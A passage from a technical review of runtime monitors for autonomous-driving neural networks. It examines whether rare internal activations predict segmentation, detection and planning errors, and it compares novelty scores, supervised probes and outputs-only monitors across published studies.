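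The most surprising images showed complicated shadows, several vehicles, or strong headlights at night, while the least surprising mostly showed empty road. A simpler measure, such as the number of vehicles, might therefore have predicted IoU just as well. Kim and colleagues did not test one, nor did they compare surprise with the network's own confidence.

The reported p-values, some below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, also overstate the evidence. The 2,186 images are video frames, and neighbouring frames can show almost the same scene, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent images would.

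The Mahalanobis form would be the better choice for a monitor because it ranked images almost identically to the likelihood-based form but processed about 55,000 pixels a second, compared with 249. An image with five classes, and thus 5,000 sampled pixels, would take about 0.09 seconds instead of 20. That is still too slow to check every frame of a 24-frame-per-second video, although a monitor could sample fewer pixels.

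### Skipping half the labels

Hyundai wanted to reduce the cost of labelling. Google's published price at the time was up to $0.87 per labelled segment. Kim and colleagues estimated that labelling one second of video would cost roughly $300 to $600, with five to ten segments per image and three workers checking each one.

They proposed labelling only the more surprising images and assuming that the network was right on the rest. To estimate how often that assumption would fail, they ranked labelled test images by Mahalanobis surprise, treated the least surprising ones as unlabelled, and counted how many of those the network had segmented badly. When they skipped up to half the images, fewer than 5% of the skipped ones had an IoU below 0.5 for vehicles, lanes or road markers. When they skipped 40%, the skipped images had an average IoU of almost 0.9 for vehicles.

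The claimed saving of up to 50% comes from this. The saving depends heavily on the definition of a bad segmentation, and the share of bad images among those skipped grew as Kim and colleagues raised the IoU threshold towards 0.9. It also depends on how common bad images are in the whole set. If 6% of all images were bad, about 6% of a randomly skipped half would be bad too, which is hardly worse than 5%.

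Surprise may not be needed if the aim is only to measure the network's average quality. If IoU has a standard deviation of 0.15 and the images are independent, labelling a random half of the 2,186 images would give the average IoU to within about 0.01. Labelling only the surprising half and counting every other image as perfect overestimates the network's quality. Surprise is more useful for finding the images that the network segments badly.

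A labelling team may accept one bad image in twenty in a test set, but a monitor that let the car trust the network on those frames would regularly miss failures.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether surprising images were better for retraining. They started with 16,750 images from a second set of recordings and added about 10%, 20% or 30% more, chosen for high surprise, for low surprise or at random. The IoU for vehicle bodies rose from 0.383 to between 0.425 and 0.442. High-surprise images did best with the smallest addition, low-surprise images with the middle one and random images with the largest. For additions of the same size, the selection methods differed by at most about 0.014, and each combination was trained only once, so these differences may be due to chance. High surprise did not reliably identify the most useful images for retraining.

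### A separate network on BDD100K

Ranjbar, Hornauer and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Monitoring of Neural Networks Using Unsupervised Feature Learning and Novelty Estimation*, also compared novelty with segmentation errors, but they computed the novelty score from a separate network, a ResNet-18 trained to treat every training image as its own class. This training requires no labels and tends to put images that look alike close together.

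The second network turns each image into a list v of 128 numbers, scaled so that the list has length 1. Ranjbar and colleagues fitted a von Mises–Fisher distribution to these lists, which is the equivalent of a bell curve on the surface of a sphere. With mean direction μ and concentration κ, the novelty score is

score(v) = −log C − κ μᵀv

where C depends only on κ and the number of dimensions. The only part that changes from one image to the next is μᵀv, so the score simply measures the angle between the image's features and the average direction. Like a single Mahalanobis distance, it would miss a gap in the training data near the average.

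BDD100K contains 100,000 driving images from the United States, mostly from New York and San Francisco. Ranjbar and colleagues trained their network on 12,454 clear-day images and tested how well the score separated other clear-day images from those taken in worse conditions. They compared the score with an autoencoder's reconstruction error, which SelfOracle also uses.

| Unfamiliar condition | Images | AUROC, separate network | AUROC, autoencoder |
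|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 396 | 0.757 | 0.612 |
| Dusk or dawn | 778 | 0.690 | 0.640 |
| Night | 3,929 | 0.804 | 0.780 |
| All three | 5,103 | 0.783 | 0.750 |

Some of the mistakes come from the labels. Ranjbar and colleagues found that some images labeled rainy looked clear, and vice versa. They also trained on images without pedestrians and treated images with pedestrians as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 0.726, rising to 0.792 when the network also received several consecutive frames and the driver's actions. This suggests that the score can respond to the contents of a scene as well as its lighting, perhaps because drivers behave differently around pedestrians.

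All these figures concern unfamiliar images. To test whether novelty also tracks errors, Ranjbar and colleagues trained SegNet, a standard segmentation network, on 729 images of clear days. They then plotted its loss, the error measure used in training, against the novelty score for day and night images. The loss generally rose with novelty, but with a good deal of scatter, and they give no correlation coefficient.

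The plot mixes day and night images, so it has the same weakness as the snowy laps in the ThirdEye test. It would slope upwards even if the score detected only darkness, as long as SegNet did worse at night. A separate correlation for the daytime images would show whether the score could also identify the harder ones.

Because the score was computed from a separate network and not from SegNet's internal states, any link between the score and SegNet's errors must come from the images themselves. A positive result therefore supports the claim that networks do worse on unfamiliar images, but not the claim that a monitor needs access to the driving network's activations. If anything, it shows that some of the warning is available without them. Ranjbar and colleagues consider this independence an advantage because the same monitor can run beside any driving function. They also acknowledge a drawback,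 which is that SegNet may perform well on some images that are novel to the other network.

### Unknown objects in detectors

A street scene may contain dozens of objects, so a single score for the whole image can easily miss an unfamiliar one. NAPTRON, a method built for object detectors, uses activation patterns to identify objects of kinds absent from the training data. Its developers tested it on three types of detector and in two settings with unfamiliar objects, and reported better results than earlier methods with no loss of accuracy on familiar objects.

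This is evidence about errors as well as unfamiliarity, because a detector that gives an unknown object one of its trained labels is always wrong. Detectors often make these errors with high confidence, so a monitor that catches them would be useful. But detectors also make other errors, such as putting a box in the wrong place, confusing a van with a truck, or missing a pedestrian.

Missed objects are especially hard for a rarity monitor to catch. A monitor that scores each detection gives no score to an object the detector doesn't report. Scoring a whole layer's activations may not help either. If the later layers don't respond to a pedestrian, their activations may resemble those for an empty road, which is one of the most common states in training.

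### Probes that learn from labelled errors

Yatbaz and colleagues took a different approach to detector errors, which they call introspection. They ran a detector on labelled data, recorded its activations, and marked the frames it got wrong. They then trained a second, smaller network to predict those errors from the activations. They first did this for detectors that draw boxes on camera images, and later for detectors that locate objects in three dimensions, using driving recordings from KITTI and nuScenes. In the 3D tests, activations from earlier layers predicted errors better than those from later layers, possibly because they still contained traces of objects that the later layers had lost.

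Such a second network is a supervised probe, and it need not use rarity. Suppose one unit of a detector is strongly active in dense traffic, which makes up 20% of the training frames. The detector misses an object in 30% of those frames and in 2% of the others. A novelty score would be low for the dense-traffic frames, because the activation occurred in a fifth of the training data. A probe trained on the labelled errors can learn to raise an alarm whenever the unit is strongly active. On new frames with the same rates, it would catch 79% of the failures, 30% of its alarms would be correct, and its AUROC would be 0.82.

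A probe's success therefore shows that activations contain information about errors, but not that their rarity predicts errors. Testing the probe only on frames with ordinary novelty scores would help show whether it relies on rarity. If it predicted errors equally well on those frames, it would be using something other than rarity. If its AUROC fell to about 0.5, rarity would probably explain most of its success.

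The probe's advantage also depends on having many labelled errors from the detector it monitors, and the probe learns only the kinds of error in those examples. If they all come from clear days, it may not work in snow. A novelty score needs no labelled errors, so it could still respond to snow, but it may raise alarms on many snowy frames that the detector handles well. The two methods could complement each other, with the probe covering known weaknesses and the novelty score covering new conditions.

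The table compares these studies with the 2026 LaneSegNet result by Advani and colleagues.

| Study | Task and data | Score | What counts as an error | Strength of association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 2018, and Kim and colleagues, 2023 | Steering, Udacity images with artificial changes | Likelihood-based surprise; Mahalanobis surprise added in 2023 | Squared steering error | Not reported image by image |
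| Kim and colleagues, 2020 | Segmentation, Hyundai video | Surprise by class, two forms | Low IoU | Spearman −0.46 to −0.72; about −0.2 for void |
| Ranjbar and colleagues | Segmentation, BDD100K | Novelty from a separate network | High segmentation loss | Upward trend, no coefficient |
| NAPTRON | Object detection, two settings | Activation patterns | Unknown object detected as a known one | Better than earlier methods, by its developers' account |
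| Yatbaz and colleagues | 3D object detection, KITTI and nuScenes | Supervised probe, not necessarily rarity | Frame the detector gets wrong | Earlier layers better than the last |
| Advani and colleagues | Lane mapping, recorded driving | Gaussian mixture | Average lane error above 0.5 metres | AUROC up to 0.729 |

The Hyundai and LaneSegNet results are the clearest evidence here that rare internal states in a driving network correlate with its errors. LaneSegNet's AUROC is lower than the roughly 0.83 that a correlation of −0.6 would imply for identifying the worst tenth of Hyundai's images. The tasks and definitions of failure differ too much for a fair comparison, but how the scores were calculated may explain some of the gap. Hyundai's score compared individual pixels with training pixels of the same class, while LaneSegNet's averaged each channel over a quarter of the map, so one badly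 drawn lane may hardly change it.

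## When do rarity and failure come apart?

Even where rare states and errors are correlated, as in Hyundai's images, a network can enter a rare state and produce a correct output, or fail in a state that was common in training. Guérin and colleagues explain both mismatches with what they call the model scope, the set of inputs on which a network is correct:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

f(x) is the network's output for the input x, and Ω(x) is the correct answer. The scope can include unfamiliar inputs, if the network generalises to them, and leave out familiar ones that it gets wrong. It is also specific to one network, so changing the architecture changes the scope even if the training data stay the same.

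*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on landing aircraft by camera, treats detecting unfamiliar inputs as at best a rough proxy for detecting errors.

### Harmless novelty

Some inputs are unusual in ways that don't affect the driving task. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) converted Udacity's colour test images to black and white and showed them to steering networks trained on images from the same source. The steering angles changed by no more than 0.006° on average. If the early layers respond to colour, a monitor that reads them could raise a false alarm on every one of these images.

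Networks can also generalise to changes that affect the whole image. Haq and colleagues studied Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, three networks trained on recordings of real roads. They matched 92 simulated drives with stretches of real road that needed similar steering, then compared each network's average error on the two sets.

| Network | Average difference in error | Pairs that differed by less than 2.5° |
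|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 0.7° | 96% |
| Komanda | 0.6° | 97% |
| Chauffeur | 2.0° | 66% |

The simulated images were outside the training data of all three networks, but only Chauffeur often did much worse on them. Haq and colleagues suggest that it had adapted too closely to the texture of real images. A novelty score computed from the camera images alone would have been the same for all three networks, so it could not have shown that Chauffeur was much more likely to do worse.

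Valid but unusual driving can also cause false alarms. Suppose hairpin bends make up 0.5% of the training frames, and the network has learned to steer through them. If engineers set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the training scores, the monitor flags 1% of the training frames. The hairpins are likely to be among them because they are rare, however well the network handles them.

Engineers cannot easily set which kinds of novelty a monitor ignores. Li and colleagues applied PCA to the internal states of four image classifiers, using familiar and unfamiliar images together, and kept the number of directions that gave the Mahalanobis distance its best AUROC for separating the two. This raised the AUROC by more than 0.10 on average. But engineers would have to choose a real monitor's directions without access to the unfamiliar images, and directions chosen for one set of unfamiliar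 images made the distance less effective on others.

### False alarms per hour

An hour of driving contains 3,600 one-second windows. At the 5% false-positive rate that ThirdEye's threshold is meant to give, 180 would set off a false alarm during normal driving. A rate of 1% would still give 36. If the network failed once in ten hours and the monitor caught every failure, there would be 1,800 false alarms for each true one at 5% and 360 at 1%. For one false alarm an hour, the rate would have to be below 0.03%.

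These figures count windows, and neighbouring windows often show nearly the same scene. Thirty-six flagged windows could be 36 separate alarms or one long alarm in an unusual tunnel. A driver might tolerate the long alarm more easily, but the false-positive rate is the same in both cases.

Cheng, who had helped develop the on/off monitor, found that it raised too many false alarms on a laboratory race track (*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, 2020). Small changes in the light during the day could set it off, even though the car was driving in the conditions it was built for. Cheng gives 1% as an example of a false-alarm rate that is too high for automated driving.

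For example, a layer might have two units that each receive two pixels, a and b. Unit A outputs 2a − b and unit B outputs b − a, with negative results set to zero. A training image with the pixels (1, 1) gives activations of 1 and 0, so the monitor stores the pattern on/off. On the road, the light changes slightly and the pixels become (1, 1.05). The activations are now 0.95 and 0.05, so the pattern is on/on and the monitor raises an alarm.

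Cheng's method prevents this by calculating in advance how far each activation could move if every pixel changed by up to a chosen amount Δ. If Δ is 0.1, A could range from 0.7 to 1.3 and B from 0 to 0.2. A is on throughout its range, but B could be on or off, so the monitor stores both on/off and on/on. A binary decision diagram can do this by not checking B, which avoids listing every pattern when many units could be either on or off. For a box monitor, the same calculation widens the box to cover both ranges.

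The result is a guarantee about false alarms. If the monitor raises an alarm, no training image is within Δ of the new image at every pixel. Engineers can apply Δ to the activations of an intermediate layer instead of the pixels.

Cheng tested the method on a network that plots waypoints for a car on the track. The ordinary monitor flagged 0.62% of normal inputs and the robust one 0.125%, a reduction of 80%. If those rates applied to one-second windows, false alarms would fall from about 22 an hour to between four and five. Cheng reports that the monitor still detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track at roughly the same rate as before, but gives no figures. The evaluation was preliminary, and it measured whether the monitor detected unfamiliar conditions, not whether the network made errors in them.

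The guarantee covers only small changes to training images, so the monitor can still flag an image of a hairpin bend, which may differ from every training image by far more than Δ. The guarantee also makes some errors impossible for the monitor to detect. If someone altered a training image by less than Δ at each pixel so that the network gave a wrong output, the monitor would always accept the altered image.

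Cheng also found that some monitors with no false alarms raised few warnings of any kind, possibly because their bounds were too loose. The version Cheng implemented calculates a separate range for each unit, so a box built from the example accepts 1.3 for A together with 0.2 for B. This combination is impossible because A reaches 1.3 only when a is 1.1 and b is 0.9, which makes B 0. The bounds can get looser with each layer until the monitor accepts almost anything.

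### Errors in ordinary states

A network can fail on a familiar kind of input because the input contains too little information. A distant pedestrian may cover only a few pixels, and a parked van may hide a cyclist. Distant pedestrians and parked vans are common in training data, so the internal activations they produce need not be rare. Ferreira and colleagues note in their 2025 survey that the best classifier then listed for ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, misclassified about 9% of the ordinary test images.

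A network that predicts where other cars will go can be wrong about a familiar scene even with a perfect view of it. Suppose 70% of the cars that approach a junction in a certain way go straight on and 30% turn right. The network has no way to tell which will turn, so if it always predicts straight on, it will be wrong 30% of the time. More training data would make the junction more familiar but would not improve the prediction.

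*SENA* (Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues, 2023) presents a monitor designed to detect unreliable predictions, whether or not the input is familiar. SENA learns from both the network's correct predictions and its mistakes on the training images. For the class "cat", it collects the network's internal states for all the training images of cats and separates the ones the network labelled correctly from the ones it got wrong. It then estimates the density of the correct states and keeps only those in the densest regions as representatives.

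SENA then measures the distances between the representatives, and from the representatives to the misclassified cats. Suppose the first set of distances runs from 1 to 6 and the second from 4 to 10, so that they overlap between 4 and 6. SENA sets its threshold at the mean plus one standard deviation of all the distances in the overlap, which might be 5.6. When the network later labels an image a cat, SENA raises an alarm if the average distance from the network's internal state to the representatives exceeds 5.6.

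On CIFAR-10, some misclassified images had internal states closer to those of correctly classified images than other correct states were. This is direct evidence that errors can occur in ordinary states, and it means no threshold on these distances could fully separate errors from correct classifications.

SENA also learns from a different kind of error than the one it must catch. The misclassified cats it learns from are cat images that the network labelled as something else. On the road, the cat monitor runs only when the network outputs "cat", so it must catch dogs and other things mislabelled as cats. Their internal states are probably closer to those of real cats, so the threshold may be too high to catch them. SENA also has few errors to learn from. Its tests used a ResNet classifier from the same source as Guérin and colleagues' ResNet-34, which misclassified only about 13 training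 images per class.

Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues compared SENA with the box monitor by Henzinger and colleagues in 38 tests. They measured performance by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which here is the correlation between whether the monitor raised an alarm and whether the prediction was wrong. An MCC of 1 means a perfect monitor, and 0 means the monitor does no better than guessing. Averaging their published results for each kind of test gives the following.

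| Unfamiliar images | Tests | Box monitor | SENA |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classes | 16 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Altered images, such as blurred or rotated ones | 16 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Images altered to fool the network | 6 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

SENA gained no clear advantage from using known mistakes. Both monitors did much better with new classes, where the classifier gets every unfamiliar image wrong. The classifier was often right about blurred and rotated images, and both monitors raised many false alarms on them.

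### Feature collapse

The failures above occur on familiar inputs. A network can also map an unfamiliar input to a familiar internal state, which researchers call feature collapse. This happened when Li and colleagues' classifier gave the dogs internal states like those it gave cats.

A simplified steering network shows the mechanism. It receives two measurements, the car's offset from the centre of the lane, a, and the depth of water on the road, b. One of its units computes

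h = 1 × a + 0 × b

All the training roads were dry, so training did not teach the network to respond to water. The dry input (0.3, 0) and the flooded input (0.3, 5) both produce h = 0.3. A monitor that reads only h cannot tell them apart, whether it uses a box, a distance or a density. If the flooded road requires different steering, the network fails even though its internal state is ordinary.

The weight of zero removes the information about the water before it reaches the layer that the monitor reads. A monitor that read an earlier layer could still detect the water, but it would also react to other differences that the network usefully discards, such as the colour of the sky.

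In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) trained a network to separate two clusters of points on a plane, then fed it a grid of unrelated points. The network collapsed the plane almost onto a line, and one point that had been far from both clusters landed on top of the training data.

In deep kernel learning, the method they studied, the training objective itself encourages collapse. The method compares the internal states of all pairs of training inputs and records their similarities in a matrix K. Its objective includes the penalty

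log |K + σ²I|

where σ² is the assumed noise and I is the identity matrix. The determinant shrinks as the states become more alike, so the network can reduce the penalty by moving them together. An ordinary classifier does not have this penalty, but its features can still collapse, as Li and colleagues' example showed.

A network can have collapsed features and still be accurate, so testing its accuracy will not reveal the problem. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) trained two small networks on two crescent-shaped classes of points. Both were about 99% accurate, but only one had collapsed features.

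The usual remedy is to require that the network neither shrink nor stretch distances too much. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes this as a bi-Lipschitz constraint, which applies to every pair of inputs x₁ and x₂:

K_L d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ K_U d(x₁, x₂)

Here f gives the internal state, d is a distance, and K_L and K_U are positive constants. The lower bound prevents collapse, in which different inputs get the same internal state. The dry and flooded roads are 5 apart as inputs, but h gives them the same value, so they violate the lower bound for any positive K_L.

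Residual connections, combined with spectral normalisation, are one way to keep different inputs apart inside a network. A layer with a residual connection outputs x + g(x), its input plus a correction. Spectral normalisation rescales the weights to limit how much g can stretch distances. If the corrections for two inputs differ by at most half the distance between the inputs, the outputs are at least half as far apart as the inputs. Two roads that were 5 apart would then be at least 2.5 apart after one such layer.

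*Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) describes another, weaker protection, which penalises the network in training when the length of a gradient differs from 1. In the example, the gradient of h is (1, 0), which already has length 1, so a penalty on h would not make the network respond to water.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested the combination of residual connections and spectral normalisation on networks trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images. For one method, the AUROC was 0.498 without the combination and 0.959 with it. For another, it rose from 0.876 to 0.958. Accuracy on familiar images also rose slightly, from about 94% to 96%. But the networks without the combination had a different, older architecture, so the combination may not account for all of the improvement.

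*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) confirmed that the constraint reduces collapse and attributed most of the benefit to the residual connections. Training a network to reconstruct its input from its internal state did not prevent collapse. The study also found that keeping features the task does not need can reduce performance. A digit classifier did worse on unfamiliar coloured digits when its design forced it to encode colour.

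In driving, the distances between inputs that the constraint preserves may also have little to do with danger. A pedestrian who covers 200 pixels of a 44,800-pixel image changes less than half a per cent of it, while a passing cloud can change every pixel. A network that preserved pixel distances would therefore change its internal state much more for the cloud than for the pedestrian. These tests also show only that avoiding collapse helps networks detect unfamiliar images. They did not measure whether it helps predict errors.

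### Perfect novelty detection on brightened images

Collapse cannot affect the perfect novelty detector that Guérin and colleagues simulated, because it identifies every unfamiliar image correctly. Their published accuracies for ResNet-34 are enough to calculate how well such a detector would catch the network's errors. In a hypothetical test set of 10,000 original CIFAR-10 images and 10,000 unfamiliar ones, the network would get 630 of the originals wrong. The detector would flag all the unfamiliar images and none of the originals, so it would miss those 630 errors.

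| Unfamiliar images | Errors among them | Precision | Recall of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightened by a factor of 2 | 1,960 | 20% | 76% |
| Brightened by a factor of 3 | 4,480 | 45% | 88% |
| Brightened by a factor of 4 | 6,210 | 62% | 91% |
| New classes | 10,000 | 100% | 94% |

The detector appears to improve as the images become harder for the network, even though it recognises them perfectly throughout. As in the earlier driving example, its recall also depends on the mix of images. If only one image in 100 came from a new class, the detector would catch 14% of all errors instead of 94%.

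The change in ranking that Guérin and colleagues found among six real monitors could also lead engineers to choose the wrong one. The box monitor clearly had the highest recall of errors but did not stand out in the same way at detecting unfamiliar images. A comparison based on novelty could hide this monitor's main advantage for a car, where a missed error may be dangerous. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* therefore evaluates every alarm by whether the prediction was wrong.

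### Density and supervision in trajectory prediction

Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) compared detecting unfamiliar driving data with detecting prediction errors in *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*. Their network predicts where vehicles and pedestrians will go in the next five seconds, using a detailed map and their movements over the previous five. They trained it on 388,406 recordings from Moscow in dry weather. Of the 36,804 test recordings, 9,939 were unfamiliar because they came from rain, snow or other cities, such as Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor.

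Two small modules were attached to the same 128 activations. One was a mixture of six Gaussians, fitted to the training states without using any errors. The other was a supervised probe trained to predict the size of the network's error. Together they added only 0.14 milliseconds to the running time.

To test how well a score predicts error, Wiederer and colleagues removed the test cases one by one, starting with the highest score, and measured the remaining error after each removal. The area under the curve of remaining error is small if the worst cases have the highest scores. The table includes a third score, based on the uncertainty of the network's own output.

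| Score | AUROC for unfamiliar scenes | Area under the error curve (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture on internal states | 0.568 | 0.440 |
| Supervised probe on internal states | 0.523 | 0.232 |
| Uncertainty of the network's output | 0.503 | 0.244 |
| Random order | 0.5 | 0.536 |
| Perfect order | not applicable | 0.190 |

The mixture was best at detecting unfamiliar scenes, but the probe was best at predicting error. The probe achieved 88% of the possible improvement over a random order, compared with 28% for the mixture. The same activations therefore contained much more information about errors than their density did.

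Even the mixture's AUROC for detecting unfamiliar scenes was close to chance, probably because the network receives only positions, movements and a map, not camera images. Snow can affect its input only by changing how people drive and walk. The network's average error was also only about 20% higher on unfamiliar scenes than on familiar ones, so even a perfect novelty score would have done little to locate the large errors.

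Rare states carried some information about errors even in the familiar scenes of dry Moscow traffic, where novelty could not help predict them, though much less than a probe could extract. Ranking the familiar scenes at random gives an area of about 0.516, half their average error. Ranking them by the mixture's density gave 0.436, which is 15% lower, while the probe's area was 57% lower. On the unfamiliar scenes, the reductions were 25% for the mixture and 56% for the probe.

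### From steering errors to lane departures

A monitor that predicted frame errors perfectly might still predict accidents poorly, because small steering errors can cancel out or build up into a drift. Haq and colleagues tested how closely average steering error and lane departure agree, using 90 simulated scenarios with varied roads, traffic and weather. In the offline test, they gave each network images from a car that followed the correct path and measured the network's average steering error. In the online test, the network steered the car. They counted an average error of 2.5° or more as large, and a distance of about one metre or more from the lane's centre as a departure.

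| Network | Small error, no departure | Small error, departure | Large error, no departure | Large error, departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The offline and online tests disagreed in 46% of the scenarios for Autumn, 63% for Chauffeur and 60% for Komanda. In all but two of these, the car left its safe zone even though the average error was small. In one such case, errors below 1° on every frame accumulated until the car was more than 1.5 metres from the centre, so a monitor trained to detect large frame errors would have had none to detect.

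The opposite mismatch, a large average error with no departure, occurred only twice in 270 drives. Haq and colleagues attribute both cases to short roads that ended before the car could drift far enough. The networks left their safe zone in 83% of the drives, so there were few chances to observe a harmless error. Even so, there would have been about 12 such cases if error and departure had been unrelated.

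These results do not show that a single bad frame is dangerous. The offline test averaged the error over a whole drive, so a 25° error on one frame in 100 would add only 0.25° to the average. If the next frames correct the error, a monitor that flags it has detected a real mistake but falsely warned that the vehicle was in danger.

Haq and colleagues also searched for road and weather conditions in which the offline test could replace the online one. They ran more than 700 scenarios, which took about 350 hours of simulation. No rule they found predicted agreement with more than 71% accuracy. For Autumn, the clearest rule predicted disagreement, which occurred in about 95% of scenarios with curved roads.

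### When the correlation should hold

A formula for the MCC brings these conditions together. Suppose a monitor flags a share u of the frames. Flagged frames fail at the rate p₁, the others at the rate p₀, and all frames together at the rate p. Then

MCC = (p₁ − p₀) × √[u(1 − u) / (p(1 − p))]

The difference p₁ − p₀ should be large when the unfamiliar part of the scene matters for steering, the network does not generalise to it, and the monitored layer still responds to it. A network trained on sunny roads that fails to detect lane markings in snow could meet all three conditions. The difference shrinks towards zero if the network still performs well in snow, or if its features collapse and the monitor flags frames more or less at random. It also shrinks when most errors come from hidden objects and ambiguous junctions, which are as common on familiar roads as on unfamiliar ones. For VAD,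 the planner that Advani and colleagues studied, novelty scores were close to chance at predicting planning errors.

The MCC also depends on the share of frames flagged. In the earlier example, where the network failed on 20% of the unfamiliar frames and 1% of the rest, even a perfect novelty score would have an MCC of only 0.23, because just 2% of the frames were unfamiliar. If snow falls for the whole drive and the monitor flags almost every frame, u approaches 1 and the MCC approaches zero. The alarm may be a good reason not to drive that day, but it can't be used to identify the most dangerous second.

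Rarity and failure can be negatively correlated. Suppose 90% of a car's driving, and of its network's training data, is in dense city traffic, and the other 10% is on empty country roads. The network fails on 2% of city frames and 0.5% of country frames. A monitor that flags the country roads as rare then has an MCC of −0.03, because the network fails less often on flagged frames than on the rest.

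## Does looking inside add anything to watching the outputs?

Internal states can predict failure without helping a monitor, because the network's outputs may already contain the same information. Suppose a planner outputs a sharply curved path on 200 of 1,000 frames and fails on 60 of those, compared with 40 of the other 800. One of its units is active exactly when the path is sharply curved. A supervised probe that reads this unit has an AUROC of 0.72, but a monitor that already has the path gains nothing from the probe.

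Advani and colleagues published the most direct test of this problem in September 2026, using LaneSegNet and VAD. They asked whether novelty scores rise with error, whether a supervised probe can predict failure from internal states, and whether internal states improve a monitor that already has the vehicle's state and the network's outputs. For the last question, they trained the same kind of monitor with and without internal states and compared the two on the same frames.

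### Lane maps from LaneSegNet

LaneSegNet draws a centre line and two boundaries for each stretch of lane. To decide whether a frame had failed, Advani and colleagues kept the predicted lanes that were within 25 metres of the car and had a confidence of at least 0.30. They paired each with at most one true lane and dropped pairs that were too far apart. They then placed 100 points along each line and measured the Chamfer distance, which averages the distance from each point on one line to the nearest point on the other, in both directions. A frame failed if this distance, averaged over all its pairs, was more than 0.5 metres. For example, a frame would fail if its predicted lanes ran parallel to the true ones but 0.6 metres to the side. A true lane that the network missed had no pair, so it did not count.

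The supervised probe was a small network that took as input 576 numbers summarising LaneSegNet's camera features and its map seen from above. The outputs-only monitor used 167 measurements of the predicted lanes, such as their confidence, length, curvature, consistency of width, and how nearly they duplicated each other. Both learned from labelled failures in the training data, and the results below come from 4,439 frames in separate recordings.

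| What the monitor reads | Method | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Internal states, map seen from above | Novelty score | 0.729 |
| Internal states, map seen from above | Supervised probe | 0.773 |
| Internal states, cameras and map | Supervised probe | 0.780 |
| Measurements of the predicted lanes | Trained monitor | 0.825 |
| Measurements and internal states | Trained monitor | 0.811 |

For LaneSegNet, the answer to the first two questions is therefore yes. Rare states went with larger errors, and a probe trained on known failures predicted failure better than a novelty score from the same layer. These results did not depend heavily on the 0.5-metre limit. When Advani and colleagues moved it between 0.3 and 0.75 metres without retraining, the AUROC stayed between 0.65 and 0.74 for the novelty score and between 0.70 and 0.78 for the best probe.

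But the outputs alone did better than either, and adding the internal states did not help. The AUROC fell from 0.825 to 0.811. More inputs give a monitor more chance patterns to learn from the training data, so its score can fall even though no information was removed. The direction of the change also depended on the training run. In the original comparison, the 95% confidence interval for the change ran from −0.035 to +0.008. When Advani and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds, the average change was +0.006, with an interval from −0.016 to +0.027. A small benefit is still possible, but these intervals make a large one unlikely.

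They also trained the two monitors separately and combined their scores, which avoids giving one small network hundreds of extra inputs. This raised the AUROC by 0.007, and the interval again included zero. If the car rejected the 20% of frames with the highest scores, 32.86% of the remaining frames would fail with the outputs-only monitor and 32.78% with the combined one, a difference of about three frames in 3,550.

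### Planned paths from VAD

For VAD, Advani and colleagues kept the two-metre limit on average path error over the next three seconds. They also counted a frame as a failure if the planned path hit another road user that the human's path avoided. In total, 1,606 of the 5,119 test frames (31%) failed.

The outputs-only monitor needed only 24 numbers: nine for the car's own motion, three for the driving command, such as a left turn, and twelve for the planned path. The probe read VAD's 512 internal planning numbers.

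| What the monitor reads | Method | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Internal states, front camera | Novelty score | 0.500 |
| Internal states, map seen from above | Novelty score | 0.526 |
| Vehicle's state and command | Trained monitor | 0.753 |
| Planned path and command | Trained monitor | 0.815 |
| Internal states, 512 planning numbers | Supervised probe | 0.844 |
| Vehicle's state, command and planned path | Trained monitor | 0.900 |
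| All of these except the camera and map states | Trained monitor | 0.890 |

Whether internal access appears to help depends on the baseline. The probe did better than a monitor that used only the vehicle's state and better than one that used only the planned path, so a study that tried just one of these would have reported an advantage for internal access. The probe had no advantage over a monitor that used both. State and path work better together because a path that covers 15 metres in three seconds is normal for a slow car but odd for a fast one.

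If the car again rejected the 20% of frames with the highest scores, the probe would catch about 49% of the failures, the outputs-only monitor 57% and the combined monitor 55%. These estimates are derived from the published failure rates among the remaining frames.

The novelty scores were no better than guessing, or barely better. This is strong evidence against using rare camera or map features to predict VAD's planning errors. It does not settle whether rare planning states would predict them, because Advani and colleagues published no novelty score for the 512 planning numbers. The gap between 0.526 and 0.844 therefore reflects a change in both method and layer. In LaneSegNet, which gives a cleaner comparison of the two methods, the gap was only 0.04.

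### Does the planned path give away the answer?

Advani and colleagues raise an objection to their own result. They calculated the failure label from VAD's planned path, which is also one of the outputs-only monitor's inputs.

Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres a second and VAD plans to cover only 15 metres in the next three seconds. Most human drivers would keep the same speed and cover 30. The average gap over the six future positions would then be 8.75 metres, far above the two-metre limit, so the plan would count as a failure even though slowing down might have been safe. A monitor could learn to predict such failures from the speed and the path, with no information about the road ahead.

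A real monitor would also have the planned path, so using it is fair. The problem is the label, which measures disagreement with one human driver. Much of that disagreement was about speed. After three seconds, 79% of the planned positions were more than one metre ahead of or behind the human's, while 31.5% were more than one metre to the side.

Advani and colleagues therefore tested two labels that depend on the car's surroundings. One marks a frame as a failure if the planned path brings the car within one metre of the true position of a vehicle or pedestrian. The other marks a frame as a failure if the car's outline would touch the edge of the road on the planned path but not on the human driver's path at the same moment. The outputs-only monitor had access to neither the positions of other road users nor the map. The table compares these labels with three based on the human driver's path.

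| Failure | Internal states | Vehicle's state, command and path | All of these |
|---|---|---|---|
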